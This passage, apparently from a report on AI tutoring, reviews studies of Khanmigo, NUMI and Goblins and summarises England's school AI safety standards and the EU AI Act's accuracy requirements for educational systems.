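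The program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil up about three percentiles. Estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor are similar, so Khanmigo may have added nothing. In the second year, 96% of pupils tried it at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were answers of a word or two, or clicks on suggested prompts. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, the researchers detected no change in how often pupils used it.

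Making Khanmigo more accurate would have made little difference to these pupils, because they hardly used it. This applies less directly to science tutoring, because a child who asks a chatbot why it rains has already chosen to seek an explanation and will probably read the reply. She may be less willing to answer three questions first, especially when an ordinary chatbot, or ChatGPT for Teens with Study Mode off, would answer her right away.

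Another experiment made the help harder to ignore. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same district practise maths for one lesson on a platform called NUMI. After a mistake, some pupils saw a worked solution, while others went through the problem step by step with an AI tutor. The tutor's first hint was often a choice between a correct first step and one based on a plausible misconception. Some pupils in each group also had to get three questions in a row right before they could move on.

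Pupils with the AI tutor were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but they worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. They did modestly better on a test a week later. Among pupils who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the main practised skill than those who saw worked solutions, though the difference was only marginally significant. The three-in-a-row rule on its own raised the share of pupils who got three in a row by 28.7 points, but it did not clearly improve their later test results. Good results during practice, with or without AI, are therefore weak evidence of learning.

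This is a demanding comparison because the worked solutions gave pupils without AI a full, correct explanation after each mistake, as a good textbook with answers would. If checked text teaches nearly as well as a tailored conversation, a science program could use checked text for common questions and the model only when a pupil remains stuck. There would then be fewer answers to check.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), an article in The Hechinger Report, describes two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. Together they appear to show that whether an AI tutor helps depends on structure. In Arizona, 6,000 middle-school pupils had access to Goblins, a maths site where an AI tutor gives step-by-step help by text, speech or drawing on a whiteboard. Teachers chose the problems and could upload their own. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored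 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. At the University of Maryland, 15 of 30 lecturers, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses, and their students became less engaged and got lower grades.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that teachers should set the problems and tightly limit what the AI does. The Arizona study involved schoolchildren learning maths, while the Maryland study involved university students in subjects from English to biology. Only the Maryland study assigned the AI at random. The Arizona pupils who used Goblins more may already have been keener on maths, so that study's positive result is less certain than the Maryland result. Problems chosen by teachers do have one advantage for accuracy, because someone who knows the answer has seen the question.

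### What official standards require

Official rules for school products cover oversight more than accuracy. England's Department for Education published safety expectations for AI products in schools in January 2025 and extended them a year later. Under these standards, developers should filter harmful content, keep records of what pupils do, alert staff to signs of danger, and test products before release. Under the extended version, products should also give hints first, and a full solution only after the pupil has made some effort. The standards set no limit on how often a product may be factually wrong.

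Under the department's general guidance on AI, schools should supervise pupils closely when they use these tools, and staff are responsible for the quality of anything they themselves produce with them. A teacher walking around a classroom of 30 screens can meet the expectation of supervision but will see only a fraction of the answers. In the Eedi trial, a teacher read every message, which went far beyond the guidance.

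The European Union's AI Act classes some educational AI systems as high-risk, including those meant to evaluate what students have learned, even if the results only determine what they study next. A science app that marks answers and selects the next lesson could count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that explains rain to a child at home probably would not. Makers of high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and design the product so that people can oversee it and step in. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for educational systems to December 2027. The Act gives no figure for appropriate accuracy, so regulators and standards bodies will have to decide, for example, whether a tutor for ten-year-olds may get one explanation in a thousand wrong.
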